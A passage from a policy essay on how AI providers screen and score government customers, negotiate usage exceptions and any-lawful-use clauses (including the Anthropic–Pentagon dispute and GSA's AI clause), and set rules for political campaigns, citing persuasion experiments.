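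In this case the tool will pick out travellers for questioning. The reviewer asks which law allows that and has a lawyer read it. According to the guidance, it is a bad sign if there is no written law, or if the law is secret or vague about the government's powers. The border police cite a public immigration act and a ministerial decree that they won't share. Until the provider sees the decree, it can treat use of the tool under that decree as having no established legal basis.

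A law does little to restrain the ministry if nobody enforces it, so the reviewer looks for a court, parliamentary committee or inspector that has the power to stop the border police and has used it. A recent judgment against the ministry that the ministry obeyed is better evidence of oversight than a constitution that promises independent courts. If the president can dismiss judges at will, or no traveller has ever managed to bring a case, the reviewer should assume that oversight is weak.

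The agency's record on rights shows how it behaves under that oversight. Under the guidance, the reviewer checks whether the agency has targeted journalists or minorities and whether it has misused similar products before. Human rights groups and local reporters will often have more information than a database. A clean record is weaker evidence in a country that imprisons reporters for writing about the police, so the reviewer should note whether anyone was free to report abuse.

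Finally, the reviewer looks at the capability requested. The same border police might want help drafting reports, a system connected to millions of travel records, or a model that can break into phones. The guidance includes questions about whether a product could be used to analyse people's data without modification, and whether other suppliers offer something similar. Wide availability doesn't make the use less harmful, so the reviewer should record it separately, without changing the risk score.

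Few applications need all of this. A library that wants to catalogue old photographs only has to explain who it is and what it wants.

### A scoring example with invented customers

A provider with hundreds of applications needs a way to compare them. In this invented example, reviewers score each customer from 0 to 3 on coercive power, weakness of oversight and capability requested. Coercive power is what the unit can do to people, from nothing (0) to detaining them or using force (3). Weakness of oversight combines the findings on law, courts and the agency's record. For capability requested, basic tools score 0, an ordinary model for office work scores 1, a model connected to large sets of personal records scores 2, and a restricted model, such as one for hacking, scores 3.

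| Invented customer | Coercive power | Weakness of oversight | Capability requested | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City library | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Tax authority | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Police contractor | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Defence intelligence agency under working courts | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Interior ministry without independent courts | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 18 |

Adding and multiplying the scores put the five customers in the same order, but multiplying puts the last two further apart. Adding gives the intelligence agency 7 and the interior ministry 8, so they would probably end up in the same tier, while multiplying gives them 9 and 18.

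The gap arises because the two methods treat oversight differently. Adding the scores lets the agency's extra point for capability offset half of its two-point advantage in oversight. Multiplying them makes weak oversight magnify the other risks, because nobody will stop a unit that misuses its power. Recorded Future's *State Digital Surveillance Risk Landscape* similarly argues that, for business travellers and foreign nationals, a country with advanced spyware may not be very dangerous if its courts and legislature supervise the intelligence services well, while one with weaker technology and few legal restraints may be worse.

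Suppose the provider has three tiers. Customers with a product below 4 confirm who they are and what they want. Those from 4 to 11 go through the full inquiry, and those at 12 or above also need approval from senior legal, security and human rights staff. The library and the tax authority fall in the first tier, the police contractor and the intelligence agency in the second, and the interior ministry in the third.

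The obvious flaw in multiplying is that a single zero cancels the other scores. An army that wants a hacking model and has perfect oversight would score 3 × 0 × 3 = 0, while a parks department with a 1 in every column would score 1 and appear riskier. If the provider numbered the same levels from 1 to 4, the army would score 16 and the parks department 8, though neither customer had changed. The ministry's score would also be only one and a half times the intelligence agency's (48 against 32). The scores only put customers in order, and a 2 doesn't mean twice as much danger as a 1, so the size of a product depends partly on how someone numbered the scale. If the scores are added instead, renumbering doesn't change the ranking, because every customer's total goes up by 3.

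Two rules address the worst problems with multiplying the scores. Reviewers never give a 0 for weakness of oversight, since no country's oversight is perfect. And anyone who asks for a restricted model goes through the verification programme for that model, whatever their total. A library that wants to probe its own network for flaws would then face the same technical checks as a bank, and the intelligence agency would face them in addition to the inquiry into its courts. With those rules, multiplying is probably the better method, because a provider most needs to identify powerful bodies that nobody supervises. The provider can use the total to decide which customers to review more closely, but shouldn't refuse a customer on the total alone.

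### Who should choose the method

In the example, the choice between adding and multiplying largely determines whether a democracy's intelligence agency gets the same treatment as an unaccountable interior ministry. The agency would prefer multiplication. A civil liberties group might prefer addition, because it keeps well-equipped intelligence services near the top of the risk ranking even in countries where the courts work. Both positions are reasonable, and choosing between them requires a judgment about how much to trust those courts, which can't be made by arithmetic.

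Sales staff shouldn't choose the method, since they can see which one lets their largest customer through. The reviewers could propose a method and test it on past cases, such as police forces that abused surveillance software and others that didn't. Outsiders, including former judges and human rights groups from several countries, could then challenge the results. The company's board would adopt the method before reviewers applied it to a live contract, and nobody could change it during a negotiation.

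Publishing the method would let customers and critics check that the provider follows it. Some applicants would tailor their answers, for example by describing a surveillance system as office software. But a government can't easily invent a court judgment against itself, so the oversight score is harder to manipulate. The company would still lack democratic authority to grade a country's courts, which was Gantt's objection to private limits in general. A legislature could set the criteria instead, at least for customers in its own country.

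### When a democracy declines

Country ratings save the reviewer work, but they describe the past. The State Department's reports on 2024 came out in August 2025. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. A reviewer scoring the country's army that November would have had good reason to give it a 1 for weakness of oversight. Parliament voted the decree down within hours, but a provider couldn't have predicted that from any rating.

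A government's rating can also change because the publisher has changed how it reports. WBHM's *State Department slashes its annual reports on human rights* describes how the department's report on El Salvador dropped its references to poor prison conditions and stated that there were "no credible reports of significant human rights abuses". The summary for Hungary included the same statement. A provider that based its oversight scores on these reports might have moved both governments into a lighter screening tier, mostly because of changes in the reporting rather than in the governments. The reports also leave out the United States, which is the largest government customer for some American providers.

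Reviewers can avoid some of this by scoring particular institutions and using several sources. The State Department's guidance recommends a new assessment before a licence is renewed, when the customer starts a new activity, and after political changes that could lead to misuse. A provider could list such changes in advance, including an emergency decree, the dismissal of senior judges or the removal of an agency's inspector, and reassess the customer whenever one occurs. This will catch sudden breaks better than slow decline, in which each new law looks too minor to change the score. Someone who hasn't seen the old score should therefore assess the country from scratch every few years.

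### When a contractor hides the user

Concealing the end user is the easiest way for an agency to avoid scrutiny. The police contractor in the example gets a product of 6 only because the reviewer knows it works for the police. If it had described itself as a software firm with business clients, it might have scored 0 for coercive power, which makes the product 0, and gone through the light check.

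If a contractor won't name its client, the reviewer can score the application as though the client were the most powerful body that might plausibly want the product. This gives contractors with innocent clients a reason to name them. The provider can also require a separate account for each public client, so that it can later suspend one without cutting off the rest. Under the State Department's guidance, resellers would carry out their own human rights checks, but they also earn money from the sale, so the provider should ask to see the results.

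Sometimes the law forbids a contractor to name its client, as with classified work. Provider staff with security clearances could check the client's identity and record only the scores in the ordinary file. If the provider has no such staff, or the client is a foreign service that won't talk to them, the provider can limit the contractor to an ordinary model, but will lose some legitimate defence work by doing so.

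### When the sales team wants a lower score

AI companies badly want US agencies as customers. *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, describes the price war for their business. After OpenAI offered its models for $1 a year in 2025, Anthropic matched the price, Google and xAI went below 50 cents, and Microsoft gave away its Copilot chatbot for a year. OpenAI now says that more than a million US public employees use ChatGPT and that its new agreement could raise this to 23 million. A reviewer who delays a contract of that size will face pressure from senior colleagues.

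Pressure on the scores can be hard to spot, because each concession may look reasonable. Suppose a sales manager points out that the country has just appointed a human rights ombudsman, and the reviewer lowers the interior ministry's score for weakness of oversight from 3 to 2. The manager then argues that the ministry will connect the model to its personal records only in a later phase, so the reviewer lowers capability from 2 to 1. The product falls from 18 to 6, the same as the police contractor's, and the ministry no longer needs senior approval. Adding the scores would have lowered the total only from 8 to 6, so multiplying them gives the sales team more to gain from each point it argues away.

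The provider can have two people separately score the risk of each large application, without knowing what the contract is worth. Each score should come with the evidence for it, and a reviewer should lower a score only for something that has already happened. The new ombudsman might justify a lower score after investigating the ministry and getting it to change something. The promise about personal records shouldn't lower the score unless the provider can block the connection until a new review.

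Small countries face the opposite risk of being scored too harshly. A ministry whose contract is worth $10,000 a year may get a 3 for weakness of oversight because nobody at the provider has time to read the country's court judgments, and the provider loses little if the ministry gives up. Once a year, the provider could compare the scores of large and small customers from similar countries to see whether money explains any difference.

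Providers will find it hardest to score a customer independently when that customer is their own government. Anthropic gave up revenue when it barred Chinese-owned firms, but the US government was unlikely to punish it for that. In June 2026 OpenAI needed the administration's approval for each customer of its newest model, while also selling to that administration's agencies. An OpenAI reviewer who wanted to give one of those agencies a 3 for weak oversight would have had to consider how the score might affect the company's next release.

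## Setting the terms of a government contract

Once a provider has examined a ministry as closely as the reviewer's score requires, the contract determines what the ministry may do with the model. The provider can hold the ministry to the usage policy that applies to every other customer. It can write a government exception, a contract that changes the policy for a named public body. Or it can sign an any-lawful-use clause, which lets a government use the model for any purpose the law allows, even one that the provider's own policy prohibits.

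### What the standard policy allows

Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Several of its bans cover work done mostly by governments. Customers may not use Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest, charge or release early from prison. They may not use it to aim weapons, manage a battlefield or find content for a government to censor. The ban on tracking people without their consent also covers analysing data already collected.

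Anthropic allows Claude to be used in other official decisions under certain conditions. If a welfare office uses Claude to recommend whether someone is eligible for a benefit, a qualified person has to review the recommendation and be able to change it, and the office has to tell the applicant that it used AI. The office can skip the review when it grants the benefit in full.

Under these terms the border police from the previous section could use Claude to sort letters about lost luggage, but not to pick out travellers for questioning. Most libraries, schools and parks departments will never need anything more. The standard policy also has the advantage that anyone can read it.

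### Government exceptions

Anthropic described its first exceptions in 2024, when it put two Claude models on Amazon's cloud marketplace for US intelligence agencies. The exceptions let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's examples were fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Anthropic kept its limits on disinformation, weapons, censorship and malicious hacking. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a fairly low level on the company's scale of how dangerous a model could be.

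The November 2026 policy addresses exceptions in only one sentence, which also appeared in an earlier version and is about tailoring restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authorities. That sentence doesn't mention foreign intelligence, name any restrictions that can never be waived, or limit exceptions to less capable models. It gives the company much more discretion than the 2024 announcement described.

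The choice of terms matters most for requests involving force or surveillance. This table shows how the November 2026 policy would treat some invented requests, with and without an exception like the one from 2024.

| Request | Standard policy | With a 2024-style exception | Any-lawful-use clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letters from residents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommend who gets a disability benefit | Yes, with the conditions above | Yes, with the conditions above | If the law allows it |
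| Choose travellers for border police to question | No | No | If the law allows it |
| Search communications for a foreign sabotage network | No | Yes, for a selected agency with legal authority | If the law allows it |
| Track citizens through location records | No | No | If the law allows it |
| Select targets for a weapon | No | No | If the law allows it |

If a provider offered every government an any-lawful-use clause, the clause would permit the most in countries where the law restrains the police least. The interior ministry with the highest risk score in the previous section might be in such a country. The provider would then have little reason to ask the ministry about its plans, since the contract would already allow nearly all of them.

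### What the public cannot see

Anthropic's policy doesn't list the public bodies that have exceptions, the restrictions the company lifted for them, or the safeguards it accepted in return. By February 2026 the company was describing the use of Claude for operational planning and cyber operations, neither of which was among its 2024 examples. Outsiders can't tell whether it had widened the exceptions or decided that the policy never barred this work.

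This secrecy also means that a Danish intelligence service asking for an exception can't find out whether a French one got better terms, so it can't tell whether the provider is treating it fairly. Legislators can't easily check whether a ministry has negotiated away a limit they assumed was in place.

Some contract terms have to stay secret, because a list of approved uses could reveal what an intelligence agency is working on. But a provider could publish the type of agency, the restriction it lifted, the limits it kept and the date of the next review. Anthropic disclosed most of that in its 2024 announcement without exposing any operation.

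### The two positions in the Pentagon talks

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was the most public argument over an exception. It concerned mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for refusing each use.

He argued that mass surveillance of Americans is incompatible with democratic values, and that it is legal in some cases only because the law has not caught up with AI. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current models are too unreliable and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He also said that the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research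 to make the models more reliable.

According to Amodei, the Pentagon would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use" and removed their safeguards in these two cases. It threatened to drop Anthropic, label it a supply chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the safeguards.

Hegseth's argument that the government decides which military uses are lawful also has a practical basis, since a commander who relies on a model doesn't want to discover during an operation that the supplier's lawyers read the contract differently. Grogan describes the government as unwilling to leave national security AI to the discretion of companies with their own usage policies and financial constraints. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation and that, as far as it knew, the two exclusions had not slowed the armed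 forces' adoption of Claude.

The Pentagon also said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to a post on longform.social. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed mainly about whether a supplier could put these limits in a contract, not about what the military planned to do. Agreeing would have given Anthropic grounds to dispute the Pentagon's later decisions and encouraged other suppliers to ask for their own limits. But without a contract term, Anthropic would have had only an assurance that bound nobody, including the next defence secretary. The talks failed, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which led to a court case.

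Anthropic's refusal over weapons is easier to defend as ordinary contracting than its refusal over surveillance. Rozenshtein's F-35 comparison is a fair objection to a supplier choosing the air force's missions, but Lockheed Martin is expected to say how fast the plane can safely fly, and Anthropic was similarly well placed to know how often its model makes mistakes. The surveillance refusal is a judgement about policy, so the complaint that nobody elected Anthropic applies more strongly to it. On the other hand, soldiers have a chain of command that can test and reject a weapon, while people under surveillance have no say in the contract and may never learn that it exists.

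### Purchased location records

As an example of lawful surveillance, Amodei wrote that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. The intelligence agencies have acknowledged that this practice raises privacy concerns, and members of both parties in Congress oppose it.

Suppose an agency buys a year of location records for the phones in one city. The records identify each phone by number, not by name. A model compares where each phone spends most nights with property records to find its likely owner. It then lists the phones that were at a protest in June and notes which of their owners also visit a mosque, a union office or a psychiatric clinic. An analyst could do this for one person in an afternoon, but a capable model would let the agency do it for everyone in the city.

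The standard policy's ban on tracking forbids this project, and the 2024 exception wouldn't apply because the work isn't foreign intelligence. Under an any-lawful-use clause, the provider would have to show that the project broke some law. The project might do so if, for instance, the agency singled people out for their political views. But to object, the provider would have to argue constitutional law with the government's lawyers, whereas under the standard policy it could point to the ban.

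In practice, "lawful" often means what the agency's lawyers believe is lawful until a court disagrees, and a court may never hear about a secret programme. What the clause permits also changes with the law. If Congress banned the purchase of such records, as Forethought proposes, every any-lawful-use contract would immediately permit less. A new statute or legal opinion could expand the permitted uses just as quickly, without anyone asking the provider.

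### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days of Amodei's statement. The contract lets the department use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI also announced three limits, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*. The department may not use the technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two are close to Anthropic's limits, which the Pentagon had just rejected.

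Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that critics asked why the Pentagon would agree to OpenAI's guardrails now. One possible reason is that, according to the article, the guardrails are rooted in existing US regulations and Defense Department policies. A limit that repeats the law places no new restriction on the department, and the department can rewrite its own policies. A contractual limit adds to the law only if it prohibits something the law permits, such as the project with the location records. Still, a limit that repeats the law has some value because it gives the supplier its own grounds to complain about a breach.

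OpenAI says that it doesn't depend on the wording alone. It criticises other AI companies for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work, and describes two further protections:

- **Technical safeguards.** Because the system runs only in the cloud, OpenAI can update its classifiers, programs that flag or block certain requests. It doesn't install models on edge devices, such as a drone's onboard computer, where they might control a weapon directly. It also says that it will not supply a model without safety training.
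- **Cleared staff.** Besides keeping cleared employees involved, OpenAI would send engineers to work with the department, Altman said, as Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports.

The cloud-only rule is probably the firmest of these protections, because the department can't avoid it by reinterpreting the contract. It doesn't prevent every military danger, since a model in a data centre can still recommend targets to people or software elsewhere. Classifiers will enforce some limits better than others. One might recognise an instruction to steer a missile, but a request to match two tables of phone records looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign spies or to residents of Ohio. Cleared employees could ask whose phones they are, but secrecy law limits whom they can tell, and their employer may not want to lose the contract.

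A safeguard can also conflict with the permission if a classifier blocks a request that the department considers lawful. The department can then argue that it isn't getting what it paid for. In a statement quoted by longform.social, OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software. That would settle such a dispute in OpenAI's favour if the contract includes the same term.

Google and xAI, which also sell models to the Pentagon, seem not to have published comparable extracts from their contracts. If the department kept to the position that Amodei described, both have presumably accepted some form of an "any lawful use" term. Altman, a competitor, guessed that xAI would offer the government whatever it wanted. Without the contracts' wording, outsiders can't tell whether either company kept any limits, or whether it enforces them through contract terms, software or staff.

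### The GSA clause

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed terms similar to the Pentagon's for the AI that it buys on behalf of other federal agencies. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The system could not have refused a request because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or of the company that supplied the model. The clause would also have overridden any conflicting terms of service from a supplier.

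The draft said suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. The law firm Baker Botts concluded that the ban on refusals targeted the layers around the model, such as filters, use restrictions and the operator's standing instructions. That would have given a provider that wanted to keep a limit a reason to train it into the model, where it would be harder to adjust for a customer with a legitimate need. Baker Botts also noted that the clause required truthful answers while banning refusals, although providers make models refuse some questions because the answers would be unreliable.

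The draft would have reached well beyond AI companies. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-employee company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to answer for its model supplier's compliance with the clause, even though it bought access through a standard online agreement it couldn't negotiate. If it was wrong about that compliance, it might have faced claims for triple damages under the False Claims Act.

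GSA published a much-revised draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the draft dropped both the any-lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals. The new licence covered only the product's commercially available features, and only for the purposes and scope of work in the particular contract or order. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence.

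A licence tied to the scope of work limits an agency only as much as that scope does. If an order covers "translation of visa applications", the agency can't use the licence to search protesters' phones, but if it covers "AI support for the department's mission", the agency can do nearly as much as under the March draft. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) advises AI providers that care how agencies use their systems to pay attention to the breadth of each order.

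GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its buying rules that it can apply before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. It stays in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent regulation, which will require another round of public comment. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists many changes but not a return to the any-lawful-purpose licence, which suggests that the June limit survived.

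The final clause still overrides a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. If an order's scope includes a use that the provider's published usage policy forbids, the government therefore has a good argument that the order prevails. A provider that objects to the use has to have it removed from the order before signing.

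The government may also suspend a model at any time and test it for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, was unsure exactly what that phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to reject companies whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final text left less room for political pressure than earlier drafts, but still left some. For example, an official annoyed by a model's refusal to help with an immigration raid might call the refusal ideological. GSA could then pressure the supplier to reconsider, even without a ban on refusals.

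### Terms worth negotiating

For most government customers, the standard policy is enough. If a customer needs more than it allows, an exception for one unit and one purpose lets the provider use what it learned from screening, whereas a clause permitting any lawful use leaves most of that information unused. But a narrow exception still has to hold when the customer wants to do more, so the details of the contract matter.

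The contract should list what the unit may do, with which data and under which law. For the border police, it might permit "summarising case files of people already under investigation under the immigration act". A list of permitted uses is safer than a list of banned ones, because the customer has to renegotiate when it wants something new. But renegotiating is a nuisance, so both sides are tempted to avoid it by agreeing on a broad phrase like "public safety".

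Banned uses need definitions too. A ban on "mass" surveillance leaves unclear whether the customer may monitor a thousand people. If "fully autonomous" means that no human takes part, a ban on fully autonomous weapons still allows an officer to approve 200 targets an hour without reading about any of them. The parties could instead require that the officer have time to examine each target and the information needed to reject it. If a limit is based on reliability, like Anthropic's on weapons, the contract should also state what test result would lift it. Otherwise the customer has reason to suspect that the supplier will keep finding new objections.

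A provider can ask for the right to audit how the customer uses the model, or to have an outsider with a security clearance do it. Governments often resist. GSA's March draft let officials test a supplier's system with benchmarks they didn't have to disclose, but let the supplier's staff look at government data only when strictly necessary. An audit right can be worthless if the customer chooses which records the auditor sees, or if no records exist.

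The contract should require the customer to notify the provider before sharing the account with another agency, connecting new data or starting to rely on a different law. GSA's final clause imposes duties of this kind on the contractor, which has 72 hours to report a material violation and seven days to report a change that significantly weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. A provider could ask its customer to meet similar deadlines. But it may never discover that the customer has failed to give notice, and a secrecy order could forbid the customer from giving it.

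The provider needs the right to suspend one function or one unit's account, because a threat to cut off an entire defence ministry is too drastic to be believable. The contract should also say how long the customer has to move essential work elsewhere. Amodei offered the Pentagon a version of this, promising to keep Claude available during a transition to another supplier so that no military operation was disrupted. Other terms in the contract can cancel a right to suspend. Both GSA drafts made the government's licence irrevocable for the duration of the work, which might have overridden a suspension right in a supplier's ordinary terms of service.

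A flow-down term makes a contractor pass its obligations on to its subcontractors. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft sorted suppliers into four roles, from the model's developer to the company that delivers the finished product, and gave each its own duties. Pullin and her colleagues point out that some of these suppliers might have no government contract and not even know they were supporting federal work. PSC called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. GSA's final clause applies the duties only to subcontractors that handle government data.

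GSA's flow-down applies the government's requirements to the model's developer. A provider that sells through a contractor also needs its own limits to apply to the agency that will use the product. It can require the contractor to copy those limits into its agreement with the agency and to name the agency's other contractors who will have access. But the contractor wants the sale and may leave the limits in an attachment that the government's standard clause overrides. The provider should therefore ask to see the signed order before opening the account.

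## Setting rules for political campaigns

A Senate campaign rarely negotiates contract terms like these. It opens an account under the provider's published policy, which is usually the only limit on what it may do with the model. The provider can screen campaigns as customers, or it can restrict certain uses for all customers, such as mass emails to voters.

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict how campaigns may use their services, though their lists of banned activities are very different. OpenAI is more cautious about the state than about campaigns. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit anyone from using its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes without its review and approval. A police force that wants help with investigations therefore needs approval first, while a campaign can start work at once if it avoids the banned activities.

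### OpenAI's ban on scaled messages

OpenAI's usage policies ban "political campaigning" without defining it. A help article, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines it as generating or distributing scaled campaign messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Scaled campaign messaging is explicit or implied political advocacy produced or sent in bulk, whether as text, audio or images. The restriction applies to all users, so a teacher volunteering for a school board candidate must follow it just as a Senate campaign does.

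A campaign can still use ChatGPT for most of its office work. OpenAI allows its use for staff memos, event planning, compliance paperwork, coding, and summaries of polls and public records. Campaigns may also use it to help write speeches or talking points that a person will deliver, and to analyse data for budgets or trends.

OpenAI prohibits campaigns from using its tools to create or automatically send emails, texts, robocalls or social media posts that advocate for a candidate. Campaigns also may not connect the tools to software that distributes such messages, or use them to decide which voter or donor should receive which message. Messages tailored to individuals or groups break the rule even if a staff member reads each one before it is sent. OpenAI also bans public-facing campaign chatbots.

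It is unclear how many messages count as "scaled". OpenAI surely allows an email telling one donor where to park and surely bans 50,000 personalised appeals, but a volunteer might ask for help with one appeal, edit it by hand and send the same text to 600 supporters. OpenAI tells campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts messages at scale or automates their distribution. The volunteer could reasonably answer no, yet the list of banned examples includes "campaign emails" with no minimum number. Audience size doesn't determine whether a use is allowed either, because a televised speech can reach a million people and still comply.

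OpenAI describes the limits as a way to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds that norms for the use of AI in politics are still developing, and that OpenAI will not run political ads on its platform this cycle. Neither document cites research on persuasion. The rule is a precaution, and OpenAI's reason for it suggests that the company could loosen it later.

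A campaign might also get permission to do more than the rules normally allow. OpenAI can grant specific partners case-by-case exceptions after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. The policy gives national security work as an example but doesn't reserve exceptions for governments. If a political party applied for one, OpenAI would have to screen it as a customer.

### Anthropic's move from campaigning to deception

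Anthropic began with a broad ban and later narrowed it. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses from using Claude for political campaigning and lobbying. An individual could ask Claude for a campaign leaflet without breaking that rule, although the ban on disinformation campaigns covered everyone. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* explained that candidates could not build chatbots that pretended to be them, and that nobody could use Claude for targeted political campaigns. The June 2024 version of the policy extended the ban on campaigning to all users, so nobody could use Claude to ask for votes or donations.

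In September 2025 Anthropic replaced the blanket ban with rules against deceiving voters, disrupting elections and targeting individuals. It described the activity that remained forbidden as "misleading or invasive". The targeting rule, which covered invasive activity, barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data".

That rule is now gone. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reported its removal on 12 November 2026, the day the new policy took effect, and a comparison of the two texts confirms it. The heading of the 2025 section on elections included "Targeted Campaign Activities". The current heading is "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes", and none of the five rules under it mentions targeting. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the year's changes as clarifications, but this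 one lets campaigns do something they could not do before. The change took effect nine days after the midterms, so the 2026 campaigns ran under the old rule.

The five rules that remain are mostly about honesty. Anthropic bans undisclosed AI calls and messages to voters at scale, content that falsely appears to come from a candidate or election authority, and false information about parties, policies or voting. It also bans disrupting the vote and using deception or intimidation to keep people from taking part. A new section on deceptive campaigns bans fake personas and hidden sponsorship for political or commercial purposes. A campaign that discloses who is speaking and that it uses AI can now ask for votes and money at scale.

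Anthropic's general privacy rules still give voters some protection, including a ban on tracking people without their consent. A campaign would probably break that ban if it matched voters to their web browsing, but probably not if it used a public register to find people who had missed the last two elections, though the wording is open to interpretation.

Google and Meta have also focused on deception. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 barred users from making misleading claims about democratic processes in order to deceive. Meta's 2024 rules for its downloadable Llama 3 models barred disinformation and impersonation without consent. Neither document banned campaigning in general.

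### One campaign, six tasks

This table applies the two companies' published rules, as they stood in early December 2026, to a hypothetical Senate campaign planning its use of AI for the next election.

| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Policy memo for staff | Yes | Yes |
| Speech for the candidate to give | Yes | Yes |
| 50,000 personalised emails to voters | No, even if staff check each one | Yes, if they are truthful and don't conceal that AI produced them |
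| Chatbot that answers voters' questions | No | Yes, if it discloses that it is AI |
| Sorting a voter file to decide who gets which message | No | Probably, if the data and methods respect the privacy rules |
| Automated calls that disclose the AI voice | No | Yes, where the law allows them |

The two policies agree on the first two tasks and disagree on the other four. A campaign that wants all six can write its memos with either model and send its emails with Claude, so OpenAI's restriction may affect which supplier gets the work more than what voters receive.

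Anthropic's policy doesn't explain whether a campaign that doesn't mention its use of AI is concealing it. Suppose each of the emails carries the candidate's signature and begins, "I was thinking about your street this morning." The candidate approved the text, so the email doesn't falsely claim to come from her, but the opening suggests that a person wrote to one voter. A line at the bottom disclosing the use of AI would remove the doubt and take almost no effort to add.

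A campaign that uses a chatbot has to tell users that they are talking to one, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. The campaign is also responsible for the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot gives the wrong closing time for a polling station, the campaign has unintentionally spread false information about voting. The campaign could reduce that risk by referring every question about voting procedures to the local election office.

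The two companies set different limits on how the campaign can use the voter file. OpenAI lets it ask which towns had low turnout, but not which residents of those towns should get a letter about nursing homes. Until 12 November, Anthropic's targeting rule would also have blocked the letter. With Anthropic, the campaign now mainly has to consider where its data came from. Using a commercial record of who had visited a cancer clinic, for example, could violate Anthropic's rule against using private health data without permission.

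US law may be stricter than Anthropic about phone calls that use AI voices. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecommunications, ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the robocall statute. That statute often requires the recipient's prior consent, so a call that discloses its AI voice may satisfy Anthropic's rule on concealment but still be illegal without that consent.

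### What the persuasion experiments found

OpenAI's precaution makes most sense if AI can change many people's votes cheaply. Two large studies from December 2025 tested how much a conversation with a chatbot changes people's opinions.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around national elections in the United States (2,306 participants), Canada (1,530) and Poland (2,118). Each participant rated the two leading candidates before and after talking with a chatbot instructed to argue for one of them. In the United States, a bot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a bot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the bots moved opposition voters by around 10 points. The researchers considered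 these effects larger than those usually found for video advertisements.

The bots persuaded people mainly with factual claims and evidence, some of it wrong, rather than psychological tricks. When the researchers stopped a bot from using facts, it became much less persuasive. Participants also knew they were talking to an AI, so there is little reason to expect Anthropic's disclosure rule to stop voters from being persuaded, though it does protect them from being fooled about who is speaking.

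In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain talk with 19 models about 707 political issues, and measured how much participants' agreement with a position changed. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a short written message by the same model. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions by up to 27 percent. Giving the model information about the participant added less than one percentage point on average.

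These results fit neither company's policy very well. OpenAI treats a mass email and a chatbot alike, although the chatbot is clearly more persuasive. The experiment in which personalisation barely mattered gives little support to OpenAI's rule against personalised messages. But it tested only how to tailor an argument, not whom to contact, so it doesn't show that sorting a voter file is useless. A campaign that finds the few thousand people who might change their minds can avoid wasting effort on everyone else.

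Anthropic's rule on false information may matter more than it seems. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. A campaign that tunes a bot to be as persuasive as possible may therefore break the rule. The provider could check for false claims without measuring persuasion.

### From an experiment to an election

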